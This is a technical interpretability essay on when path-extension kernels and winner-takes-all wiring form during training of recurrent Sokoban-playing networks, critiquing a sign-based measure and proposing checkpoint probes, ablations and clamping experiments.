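The researchers tracked two numbers. The *self-connection strength*, $s$, is how strongly the short-term channels for a direction feed activation back into that direction. The *cross-inhibition strength*, $c$, is how strongly they act on the channels for other directions, and it is negative when they suppress them. The researchers then combined the two into a single measure:

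$$M = \frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

$M$ lies between −1 and +1. It is +1 when each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others, as winner-takes-all wiring requires, and −1 when each direction suppresses itself and reinforces the others.

For the first 10 million training steps, both strengths stay close to zero and $M$ stays close to −1. Between 10 and 19 million steps, $M$ rises to +1. The strengths then grow until the self-connection is about 0.5 and the cross-inhibition about 0.2 in magnitude. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the change in $M$ as a sharp transition.

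The change in $M$ was sharp relative to the whole run, taking 9 million of the 2.003 billion steps, or less than half a percent. But it took nearly as long as all the training before it, about 1,760 rounds compared with 1,950.

### What a jump in the measure means

Multiplying both strengths by the same positive number leaves $M$ unchanged, and $M$ equals +1 whenever $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative, however small they are.

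| Self-connection | Cross-inhibition | $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0.001 | −1 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | −0.002 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +1 |

The last two rows have the same score, although the strengths in the last row are 50 and 100 times larger. The first and third rows differ by about a hundredth in the self-connection and far less in the cross-inhibition, yet their $M$ scores are at opposite ends of the range. So 19 million steps is the point by which both strengths had the right sign, not when the wiring became strong.

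The formula also helps interpret the 9 million steps in between. $M$ is between −1 and +1 only while the two strengths have the same sign. If the researchers computed $M$ from the two overall strengths, it left −1 when one of them changed sign and reached +1 when the other did, so the transition is roughly the time between the two sign changes. $M$ does not indicate which strength changed sign first. For example, strengths of 0.03 and 0.01 give 0.5, and so do −0.01 and −0.03. In the first case, each direction reinforces itself but does not yet suppress the others, while in the second, each suppresses the others but does not yet reinforce itself.

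The starting value of −1 probably means little, because training begins from random weights, and averages over random weights are small numbers of either sign. If the two signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, one network in four starts at −1 and one in four at +1. A network that started at +1 could learn exactly the same wiring while $M$ stayed at +1 throughout, and its curve would show no transition. The fact that $M$ stayed near −1 for 10 million steps instead of wandering is a little more interesting. Either the weights hardly moved, or training pushed them weakly in the wrong direction, and $M$ doesn't distinguish these.

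Near-zero strengths also don't imply near-zero weights. The researchers found the winner-takes-all pattern in the finished network by averaging many kernels, and if the two strengths are the same kind of average, individual weights can be much larger. For example, the average of 16 random weights centered on zero is typically a quarter of the size of a single weight. The kernels between these channels may therefore have had some effect early in training, but not one that was consistent across channels.

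### From the right signs to a working competition

The size of the weights matters because the wiring works by amplifying a lead. The two-channel model of competition between down and right shows by how much, if each direction now also receives a constant input $u$ from the encoder and the extension kernels:

$$d_{\text{new}} = s\,d + c\,r + u_d, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = s\,r + c\,d + u_r$$

(The suppression $k$ in the earlier version of the model is $-c$.) When the activations settle, $d_{\text{new}} = d$ and $r_{\text{new}} = r$. Adding and subtracting the equations then gives

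$$d + r = \frac{u_d + u_r}{1 - s - c}, \qquad d - r = \frac{u_d - u_r}{1 - s + c}$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the lead of one direction as a share of the total. The wiring multiplies the lead that was already in the inputs by

$$\frac{1 - s - c}{1 - s + c}$$

With strengths of 0.5 and −0.2, this factor is 2.33. Inputs of 0.52 and 0.48 settle at 0.78 and 0.65, so the lead grows from 4% to about 9% of the total. With strengths of 0.01 and −0.002, the factor is 1.004, and the wiring has practically no effect.

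Suppose both strengths change at a steady rate from the start of training. In this invented example, $s$ rises by 0.001 every million steps and crosses zero at 10 million, while $c$ falls by 0.0004 every million steps and crosses zero at 19 million.

| Training steps (millions) | $s$ | $c$ | $M$ | Lead multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.005 | 0.0056 | −1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0036 | −1 | 0.99 |
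| 15 | 0.005 | 0.0016 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.009 | 0 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.09 | −0.032 | +1 | 1.07 |
| 510 | 0.5 | −0.196 | +1 | 2.29 |

This example matches each published milestone: $M$ sits at −1 up to 10 million steps, reaches +1 at 19 million, and the strengths end up near 0.5 and 0.2. All of the changes are gradual. When $M$ reaches its maximum, the self-connection is less than 2% of its final size, and there is no useful competition between directions yet. On a graph whose axis runs up to 0.5, the strengths would look flat for the first 19 million steps.

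Weights rarely grow linearly in real training, and the FAR.AI network's strengths may well have started growing faster around 10 million steps. That would be a genuine transition, but the evidence would have to come from the raw strengths. Those were close to zero for the first 10 million steps and reached their final size only after $M$ had stopped changing.

The wiring's effect may still change sharply later in training. The network has between two and four short-term box channels for each direction. If two channels for down feed each other as well as themselves, and two channels for right do the same, the model's strengths double, to 1.0 and −0.4. The term $1 - s + c$ is then −0.4, and instead of settling, the lead grows at every operation until the squashing functions cap it and one direction wins outright. In the model, the wiring switches from amplifying a lead to picking a winner when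 $s - c$, summed over the channels, passes 1. Even if the weights grow slowly, this switch could be quite abrupt, and it could come long after 19 million steps.

To find out when this wiring appears, the researchers could run earlier checkpoints on their level with two equally good routes, with and without the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels. This would show when removing those kernels starts to make a difference.

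### The missing curve for extension kernels

Taufeeque and colleagues also write that the extension kernels and the winner-takes-all kernels emerge in distinct phases of training. If so, that would bear directly on whether planning forms in stages, but they track only the winner-takes-all kernels and don't report when paths start to lengthen.

The two competition strengths don't show when plan extension formed. Competition takes place on a single square, so it depends on the middle cell of each kernel. Extension moves activation to the next square, so it depends on the cells beside the middle. In the simplified formula for a box-right channel, the self-connection corresponds to $w_0$, and the extension weights are $w_f$ and $w_b$. All three can belong to the same 3×3 kernel, but training can change one without the others. A channel might learn to hold its own activation at 19 million steps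 and learn to pass it forward at 5 million or at 50 million. The published curves fit either order. They also fit the possibility that $w_f$ and $w_b$ appeared at different times, which would mean that forward and backward planning did too.

The claim is also absent from the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path channels, the extension kernels and the pruning of a trained network there, but don't mention when the channels or kernels formed.

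Filling the gap would take little new work. To compute the two strengths, the researchers must have had the network's weights from the first 19 million steps, and they also had the procedure for averaging extension kernels that they used on the five finished networks. Applying it to the early weights would give one curve for the average forward weight and one for the average backward weight. Raw values would be better to plot than a normalised measure like $M$, which would again show only when the weights acquired the right sign.

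Such curves would still show only when the weights appear, not when the behaviour does. An extension weight of 0.01 passes on so little activation that a path would fade after a square or two, so the relevant point in training is when the weight becomes large enough to carry a path across a typical level.

### One run, labelled from its end

The timings of 10 and 19 million steps come from one training run, so another network with the same settings might reach $M = +1$ at 12 million or 60 million steps instead of 19 million. The random starting weights alone could change the timing, since a network can start at +1 by chance.

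The measure also depends on knowing which channel stands for which direction, and the researchers appear to have taken these labels from the finished network. The labels are therefore least reliable early in training, which is the period the dates describe. This doesn't undermine the value at the end of training, because the researchers labelled the channels by their activations and not by the weights between them, so the labelling didn't guarantee that the finished weights would have the winner-takes-all signs.

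At 5 million steps, the network may have planned downward pushes in a channel that later became an entity channel, and pushes to the right in one that later lost its role. These two channels could already have been competing, but $M$ would not include them. It would contain only the weights between channels that had not yet taken on their final roles, and those weights would naturally be close to zero. Some channels in the finished network also mark a planned move with a negative value, so a suppressing weight in such a channel can be positive. An analysis that adjusts for this uses the finished network's signs, but a channel may have had a different sign earlier in training. The transition between 10 and 19 million steps could therefore be when the channels settled into their final roles, with some form of competition already in place.

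How likely this is depends on how often channels change roles during training. Once the rest of the network relies on a channel for downward pushes, changing its role would hurt performance, so large changes seem more plausible in the first few million steps than later.

Relabelling the channels at each checkpoint would test this. The group's labelling program could do the relabelling, but it makes mistakes even on the finished network. Its AUC threshold may also be too strict for an early checkpoint, where a channel could track downward pushes fairly well and still miss the cutoff. A lower threshold would admit more wrong labels. If the curves from the relabelled channels and the final labels began rising at about the same time, the date would be much more convincing.

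### Four more networks without dates

In an earlier version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues listed their reliance on a single network as a limitation. They were fairly confident that their results would hold for any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, but could not prove it. As indirect evidence, they noted that several groups had independently trained the same architecture, and that all the resulting networks performed similarly and used extra computation. This suggested that training tends to arrive at the same algorithm.

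The later version adds the four networks trained from other random starts. Their results largely support the prediction, but only for the end of training. The researchers give no checkpoints or dates for these four, so the replication shows what the networks learned but not when, and the five networks could have developed the same design in different orders.

$M$ has another problem in some of the four networks, where the weights between directions are weaker than the self-connections but not negative. With such weights $M$ would never reach +1. For strengths of 0.5 and 0.1, for example, it is 0.67. By the standard used for the original network, the transition would still be incomplete at the end of training, even though the network might choose between routes well with the help of the $j$ gate and its squashing function. Comparing dates across several runs would need a different criterion,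 such as the first checkpoint at which the network reliably settles on one of two equal routes.

### Two timelines that don't line up

The sign change in the FAR.AI network falls inside the window that the Cambridge group probed, the first 50 million steps. These are the dated events for both networks:

| Event | Network | Training steps | Share of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ begins to rise from −1 | FAR.AI | 10 million | 0.5% |
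| $M$ reaches +1 | FAR.AI | 19 million | 0.95% |
| Most of the benefit of waiting is present | FAR.AI | within 70 million | 3.5% |
| Plans are readable and improve with extra ticks | Cambridge | early in the first 50 million | under 20% |

For several reasons, the data in these rows don't support a single sequence in which plans become readable, the network learns to choose between them, and extra time then begins to help.

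The obvious difference is the learning rate, which fell eight times faster in the Cambridge run, but this early in training it matters less than the lengths of the two runs suggest. Adding up the learning rate over all the steps so far gives a rough idea of how far training could have moved the weights. By that measure, 19 million steps in the FAR.AI run correspond to 19.7 million in the Cambridge run, and 50 million Cambridge steps correspond to about 45.5 million FAR.AI steps. Differences of 10% or less are too small to affect a comparison this coarse.

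The rewards and the inputs differ far more. An untrained agent fails most levels, and over 120 steps the FAR.AI agent loses 12 points in step penalties, before discounting, while the Cambridge agent loses about 1.2. Putting one box on a target makes up for a twelfth of the FAR.AI agent's loss and most of the Cambridge agent's, so the two networks received quite different rewards early in training. The FAR.AI network also had to learn which colours mean walls, boxes and targets, which the Cambridge network received as separate yes/no values. Either difference could change when the wiring appears by millions of steps, and it isn't clear in which direction.

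The events also differ in kind. A probe can read a plan from a network whose directions don't compete, because a route is just as readable when nothing suppresses its rivals, provided the rivals are rare. And weights can have winner-takes-all signs long before they affect a move. So even if the two networks had been trained identically, the probe scores and $M$ need not have risen together. The Cambridge network has no curve of $M$ to compare with its probe scores, since nobody has identified its path channels. The comparison would be much easier in the FAR.AI network, whose channels are already labeled and where the only new work would be training probes on its early checkpoints.

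Of the later events, only the benefit of waiting occurs in the same network as the sign change. But the 70 million steps that Taufeeque and colleagues give is an upper limit on when the gain began, and it may have begun before 19 million steps. A later start would be consistent with the idea that competition between routes has to become strong before extra time helps, but also with many other explanations, including longer paths or better recognition of which pushes lose the level.

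It might be better to compare the networks at equal skill, by taking the checkpoint at which each first solves half of the unfiltered levels and checking which parts of the planner it has. That requires solve rates from during the transition, but the FAR.AI network's 95.4% on unfiltered levels was measured at 100 million steps, five times the step count at which the transition ended. It doesn't show whether the network was solving 5% of levels or 80% when the signs changed.

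What the transition means depends on how the solve rate changed between 10 and 19 million steps. If it rose sharply, the competition between directions might have helped make the network good at Sokoban, or some other improvement might have led to both. If the network already solved most unfiltered levels by 10 million steps, the self-connections and cross-inhibition in its future path channels were still close to zero at that point, so it must have chosen its moves in some other way.

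## Which parts could form first, and whether local rules precede planning

No published measurement shows when the FAR.AI network learned to extend paths, or whether it learned to extend them forward and backward at the same time. Some orders are more plausible than others because the parts of the planner depend on one another, and training strengthens a part only if it helps the network earn or predict reward. Such arguments about order are inferences from the trained network's wiring and the rules of the game, and data from early checkpoints could overturn any of them.

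### Three possible orders

The encoder's marks beside boxes and targets, the extension kernels and the winner-takes-all wiring might all form over the same stretch of training, perhaps because none of them is much use without the others.

Or the network might learn in stages. It would first learn local rules, which choose a move based on nearby squares without working out a path to a target. Then it would learn to extend paths, and finally to choose between them.

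Either direction of extension, backward or forward, might also form before the other, whether or not local rules came earlier.

| Order | What early checkpoints would contain | How an early checkpoint would play |
|---|---|---|
| All parts together | weak extension kernels and weak competition, growing in step | poorly, then better on short and long routes at about the same time |
| Local rules, then extension, then choice | encoder marks without working extension kernels | well on short pushes, with little gain from extra ticks |
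| Backward extension before forward | paths that grow only from targets | distant targets affect which way it pushes a box |
| Forward extension before backward | paths that grow only from boxes | only nearby targets affect which way it pushes a box |

The winner-takes-all wiring had the right signs by 19 million steps, but without matching dates for the extension kernels that result fits every row.

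### What the encoder can earn alone

A local rule needs no recurrence. Suppose a box has a target directly to its right and the agent directly to its left. In a box-right channel, the hidden state on the box's square is roughly

$$h \approx o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j)$$

If $o$ responds to the box, $i$ to a target one square to the right and $j$ to an agent one square to the left, then $h$ is large only when all three are in place (assuming $\mu$ is close to zero). With this rule, the network would push the box onto the target without planning. The encoder feeds every gate directly, so one tick would be enough. Nobody has checked whether the network ever had such a rule, but the architecture makes it easy to learn.

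The encoder can also supply rough directions over longer distances. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many of its kernels in the finished network detect whether the agent or a target lies some squares away in a particular direction. These kernels reach four squares each way. If a box and a target occupy random squares of the 8×8 playable area, the target is within reach about 65% of the time. So an early network could push most boxes roughly towards a target before it had any extension kernels, though it would often fail where a wall stood in between.

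Early in training, the reward favours short pushes, even some that make the level unsolvable. In the FAR.AI network's training, pushing a box onto an adjacent target immediately earns 1 point, minus a 0.1 step penalty. A win 30 steps away is worth about 4 points after discounting. Ignoring step penalties and the other boxes, a 1-point push that makes the level unsolvable is the better choice if the agent's chance of winning otherwise is below one in four. An untrained agent's chance is far lower, so training should strengthen short-sighted pushes at first and start to weaken them only after the agent wins more often.

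Results from weaker networks suggest that a network can earn much of the reward in the training levels without much planning. The memoryless network that Guez and colleagues used to filter levels solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. Taufeeque and colleagues also report results for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and makes one tick per move.

| Levels | DRC(1,1) | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 89.4% | 99.3% |
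| Medium | 28.1% | 76.6% |
| Hard | 7.8% | 42.8% |

Both networks trained on unfiltered levels, where the gap is only ten points. DRC(1,1) can carry a path over from one move to the next, so it doesn't rely purely on local rules. Six extra steps before its first move raised its score on unfiltered levels to 92.6%, so it probably does some slow planning. A network with no extension would presumably score below 89.4%, but nobody has measured how far below.

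### What each direction of extension adds

The direction to push a box depends on what lies ahead of it. A path channel marks a push on the square the box will leave, so a distant target can affect the push only if activation from the target reaches the box's square. Backward extension carries the activation there.

In the simplified formula for a box-right channel, $w_0$ preserves a square's own activation, $w_f$ passes activation to the right and $w_b$ passes it to the left. Suppose the encoder marks the square next to a target, and the box is $m$ squares to the left of that mark. Activation from the mark has to move left $m$ times to reach the box, plus once for each move right along the way, and each move left multiplies it by $w_b$. Everything the target contributes to the box's square therefore contains at least $m$ factors of $w_b$, so if $w_b$ is zero, the contribution is zero, however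 large $w_f$ is.

In this model, only backward extension is useful on its own. With $w_f$ at zero and a positive $w_b$, the target's activation still reaches the box. Paths growing forward from a box spread in every open direction, and one may reach a target, but this does not change anything on the box's square.

Handling obstacles also takes the backward kernels, because a wall at the end of a path from a box matters for that box only if the negative value travels back to it.

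Forward extension becomes useful once backward extension exists. It can complete a route sooner, because a long path growing from both ends needs at best about half as many operations as one growing from a single end. It also prunes paths that have grown back from a target and hit a wall.

Completing the route sooner does not speed up the choice of the first push in this model, because the target's activation still has to cross all $m$ squares to reach the box. Extra speed probably helps little on the training levels. Giving the finished network six extra steps (18 ticks) before its first move raises its score on unfiltered levels only from 99.3% to 99.7%. The same extra time raises its score on hard levels from 42.8% to 49.7%, but the network never trained on those. An early network with weaker kernels would plan more slowly and might gain more from a second direction of growth.

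Pruning a target's path depends on even more existing parts, because it helps only if the network already has long paths growing from targets and some competition between directions. The wall's negative value travels away from the box, towards the target, so it doesn't directly determine how the network pushes that box. It helps by weakening a failed branch so that a competing branch can grow.

These arguments suggest that local rules form first, then backward extension, then forward extension. They are weaker evidence about when the winner-takes-all wiring forms. Competition has no effect until two directions are active on the same square, which the encoder can cause from the start because it marks several directions around each box. But the network's final layers already pick a single move, so competition between channels adds little to a plan one push long. It adds more when an agent might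 otherwise switch back and forth between two long routes. Switching from pushing a box right to pushing it down takes at least two extra moves, which reduces the FAR.AI agent's total reward by at least 0.2 and the Cambridge agent's by at least 0.02. Competition therefore probably becomes more valuable as paths lengthen, and it may do so sooner in the FAR.AI network.

Committing to a route can also keep a network from taking a shorter one. Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through five hand-built levels to open a shorter route for a box. The Cambridge network switched to the new route in three levels and kept the old one in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. When they instead added a wall that blocked the planned route, the network found another way in all five examples.

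### Where the argument could fail

The real network also has connections that the one-channel model omits, such as pool-and-inject, which copies the highest activation in each channel to every square of the board. If a path growing forward from a box became stronger when it met a target, every square could receive a signal that some rightward path had reached a target. The signal would not identify the box, so it would be most useful when only one box was left. Forward extension could therefore be useful without any backward kernel.

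Forward paths could also help the network predict reward before they help it choose moves. If a box's path can't be extended in any direction, the box is stuck, and if it is stuck away from a target, the level can't be solved. Training the value output also changes the recurrent layers that the policy uses, so forward paths might form because they make reward predictions more accurate.

The argument is also only about which weights the reward can strengthen, but weights can grow for other reasons. Training starts from random weights, so one network might start with useful forward weights and another with useful backward ones. If the two directions form within a few hundred thousand steps of each other, these initial differences could affect their order more than the dependence between them does.

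### Short plans before long ones

Planning can seem to arrive in stages even if only one weight changes, and changes smoothly. In the one-channel model, the target's activation reaches a box $m$ squares away with a strength of about $w_b^m$, counting only the most direct route and ignoring $w_0$.

| $w_b$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 4$ | $m = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
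| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.0007 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

When $w_b$ is small, the training signal also shrinks quickly with distance. A small increase in $w_b$ changes the activation at a box $m$ squares from the mark by $m\,w_b^{m-1}$ times that increase. At $w_b = 0.1$, this factor is 1 for a box one square away and 0.004 for a box four squares away. Training would therefore strengthen the kernel almost entirely on cases one square beyond the encoder's reach. The network applies the same kernel at every square and tick, so a weight learned on short cases also extends longer paths.

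This blurs the line between local rules and planning. An extension kernel is itself a rule about neighbouring squares, roughly "if a push right from the next square is good, so is a push right from this one". Applied once, it is a local rule that reaches one square further than the encoder, but applied nine times per move with a weight near 0.8, it builds a route. If the network developed this way, the rule's range would have grown gradually with the weight, and planning would not have replaced the local rule at any particular point in training.

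### Short-sighted habits in the finished networks

If local rules came first, some might survive in the finished networks, and several habits look like survivals.

One part that could form first is the preference for straight routes. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a 13-square route and a 7-square route into the FAR.AI network's starting hidden state, each with two squares left to fill. The network chose the longer route because the linear extension kernels completed it with a higher activation. When the researchers left three squares unfilled on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. The outcome depended on the last few squares, not on the length of either route.

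A preference for going straight would also help an agent that couldn't plan. After pushing a box to the right, the agent is already on the correct side to push it right again, and the encoder can detect this. "Keep pushing" is a simple local rule. It is not known whether the network learned this rule before the linear kernels, or whether those kernels are the only reason it goes straight.

The evidence for rules against deadlocks, positions in which a box is stuck for good, is weaker than it looks. The main evidence is that the FAR.AI network tended not to follow box-probe edits that would have left a box stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues give the example of a push against a wall when the rest of the route required the box to come away from the wall again. Avoiding that push depends on the rest of the route, so it isn't strictly a local rule. They also suggest that the network may have malfunctioned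 because they edited only one square at a time, leaving activations elsewhere that still described the old plan and contradicted the edit. Their 2025 paper attributes some negative activations in the short-term channels to deadlock prevention but does not trace how this works.

The clearest habit is pushing a nearby box onto a nearby target too soon. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the FAR.AI network solved only with six extra steps. They found that without those steps, it placed its first box about four steps too early.

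The corridor levels are designed to provoke this mistake, because the obvious push seals off the far box. The Cambridge network needs more extra moves to avoid it as the corridor gets longer. (Bush and colleagues' appendix lists corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares but gives 4 instead of 6 when reporting the result. The list is probably right, since 6 keeps the spacing even.) In all five of their decoded examples, the plan after the third tick was the short-sighted push, and five extra moves were enough for the network to solve the level.

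The network also revises whole routes. Bush and colleagues show five levels in which it first plans a short route that cannot work and then replaces it with a longer one. In five others, it first plans to push two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them.

### Why these habits don't date anything

Within a puzzle, the local rule acts first and the planner corrects it later. This order follows from the architecture, so it isn't evidence that the local rule formed first during training. The encoder's marks reach the hidden state in the first convolution, while a path along a 14-square corridor needs many more convolutions. Any DRC with both abilities would respond to nearby objects first, even if it had learned to extend paths before it learned the short push.

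Late in training, the FAR.AI network benefits less from extra thinking time on medium levels, and Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that it learns better heuristics for when to think. If they are right, some simple rules form after planning does.

Pacing is a likely example. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses 0.1 reward per step and leaves the board unchanged. Most of these circles start in the first five moves of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that forcing six extra steps of computation at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these agents often stood still instead of circling. Circling helps only if the extra computation improves the plan, so the network probably learned this habit after it had learned to extend paths, although accidental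 circles would have been common before that.

An early habit could also persist because it rarely does harm. The network solves 99.3% of unfiltered levels, so pushing too early seldom lowers its reward when it trains on them. Levels like those in the corridor set might be too rare for training to have taught the network to wait.

### A maze network that eliminates dead ends

Planning could instead have grown out of a local rule that eliminates squares. FAR.AI's earlier maze network seems to work this way. Researchers trained it on 9×9 mazes to mark the squares between a start and a goal, and stopped it after a random number of iterations so that it needed a usable answer at any time. It then solved a 33×33 maze.

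In a maze without loops, elimination alone is enough to find the route. The negative marks move back from each dead end one square per iteration, so a side branch three squares long disappears in three iterations, and the squares left after all the branches have gone form the route. The time depends on the length of the longest dead-end branch, not the length of the route. This procedure doesn't need to extend a plan from the start towards the goal, although this network also spreads positive values from both ends. The evidence for this procedure is a series of pictures of the network's output over 40 iterations on one maze, and the researcher did not examine the weights.

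Negative values have a similar use in Sokoban. A box in a corner without a target can never move again, so a right push into that corner should have a negative value. If the wall leading to the corner has no targets, the earlier right pushes along that wall are bad too. The network would spread this information through the backward kernels, which also carry a target's activation to a box.

The extension kernels might therefore have first spread warnings about pushes that lose the level, and only later carried routes to targets. That would reverse part of the staged order, since a form of pruning would exist before there were plans to prune. An early checkpoint could test this guess. If it is right, the backward kernels would carry negative values from corners before positive values from targets.

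### Circuits whose formation researchers have tracked

Researchers know more about how certain circuits form in transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. Each sequence came from a different chain, so the network had to work out the probabilities from the sequence itself.

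At first the networks gave every symbol the same probability. Later they based their predictions on how often each symbol had appeared so far, which is better but not optimal. They then switched rapidly to the correct method, which uses how often each symbol had followed the current one. Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that learning the simpler method may delay learning the correct one.

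If Sokoban networks behave similarly, local rules would form first and might delay planning, because an agent that already collects most of the reward has less to gain from a better method. But local rules might also speed up planning in reinforcement learning, because a Sokoban agent's moves determine which positions it learns from, while a transformer learning to predict symbols sees the same kind of data whatever it predicts. An agent that never places a box receives no positive reward, and local pushes might bring it to positions where planning increases its reward.

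*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) supports the opposite hypothesis, that parts which seem to appear together may have developed separately. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, it predicts "B". Performance often improves abruptly when this ability forms. The researchers studied a small network with one such abrupt change. They clamped parts of the circuit, fixing what those parts computed throughout training, and watched how the remaining parts developed.

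They identified three main sub-circuits, each of which develops smoothly. One early sub-circuit makes each position attend to the symbol before it. Clamping it alone substantially changed the loss curve, but other interacting sub-circuits still had to form.

Performance can rise abruptly even when the parts it depends on strengthen steadily. If performance is the product of three strengths that each rise steadily from 0 to 1, it is only 0.125 when each strength is 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 when each is about 0.8. The Sokoban planner has a similar structure, because a target influences a distant push only if the encoder marks the target, the kernels carry the activation and the later layers read it out. Neither a sudden jump in the solve rate nor steady improvement would therefore show whether these parts formed together or one after another.

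Both studies concern transformers that learn from fixed sequences, so they show which patterns of development are possible, but not which one a Sokoban network follows. Clamping is more useful here than their findings, because it tests whether one part depends on another.

### The measurement that would decide

Plotting the average forward and backward weights over training would show which rise first, but not when either set becomes strong enough to matter. Researchers would also need to test what the kernels do.

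A direct test would put one box and one target in a straight corridor on a large board, which the recurrent layers can process. At each checkpoint, researchers would record the activation on the box's square with and without the target. A difference when the target is beyond the encoder's reach from the box would show backward extension. To test forward extension, they would record the activation on a square well ahead of the box, with and without the box. Pool-and-inject would disturb both comparisons, but its contribution is the same on every square, so researchers could hold it fixed while adding or removing the target or box.

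Ablation would show which direction the network relies on to solve levels. At each checkpoint, researchers would zero the backward weights between box-movement channels, measure the solve rate, restore the weights, and repeat this for the forward weights and for both together.

| Result at a checkpoint | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| No removal matters | the network plays by local rules |
| Only removing backward weights matters | backward extension is in use first |
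| Only removing forward weights matters | forward extension is in use first |
| Removing either is as harmful as removing both | each direction needs the other |
| Removing both is far more harmful than the two separate losses added together | either direction can stand in for the other |

Most individual kernels don't have the clear pattern of the average, so zeroing a weight might damage something unrelated to planning. Removing the same number of similar-sized weights elsewhere would give a baseline. Medium levels should be more informative than unfiltered ones, because an agent with local rules could do well enough on unfiltered levels to hide the loss of planning.

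Researchers could run an easier test, without channel labels, by counting how many extra moves the network needs at each corridor length at each checkpoint. An agent with only local rules should fail however long it waits, while one that extends paths should succeed given enough time, with longer corridors taking more. The Cambridge group could run this test on the 50 checkpoints it has already used, although the results would show only when path extension forms, not whether it runs forward or backward.

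Testing whether forward extension depends on backward extension would require intervening in training. Researchers can't identify the backward weights in a new network, because a weight's role depends on its channel's direction, which the network has not yet assigned. For example, the left-hand cell of a kernel serves forward extension in a channel for right pushes and backward extension in one for left pushes. One way around this is to keep a trained network's encoder and channel labels, reset the kernels between its path channels to random values, and train again, holding the backward weights at zero in some runs and at their original trained values in others.

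If the dependence argument is right, the forward weights should grow sooner in the runs with working backward weights. If they grow equally fast in both conditions, the argument is wrong, and some other use, such as predicting reward, must explain their growth. The runs might not need to be long, as the original network already solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels by 100 million steps. Each condition would need several random initializations, because in a single run a regular order can't be distinguished from an effect of the initial weights.
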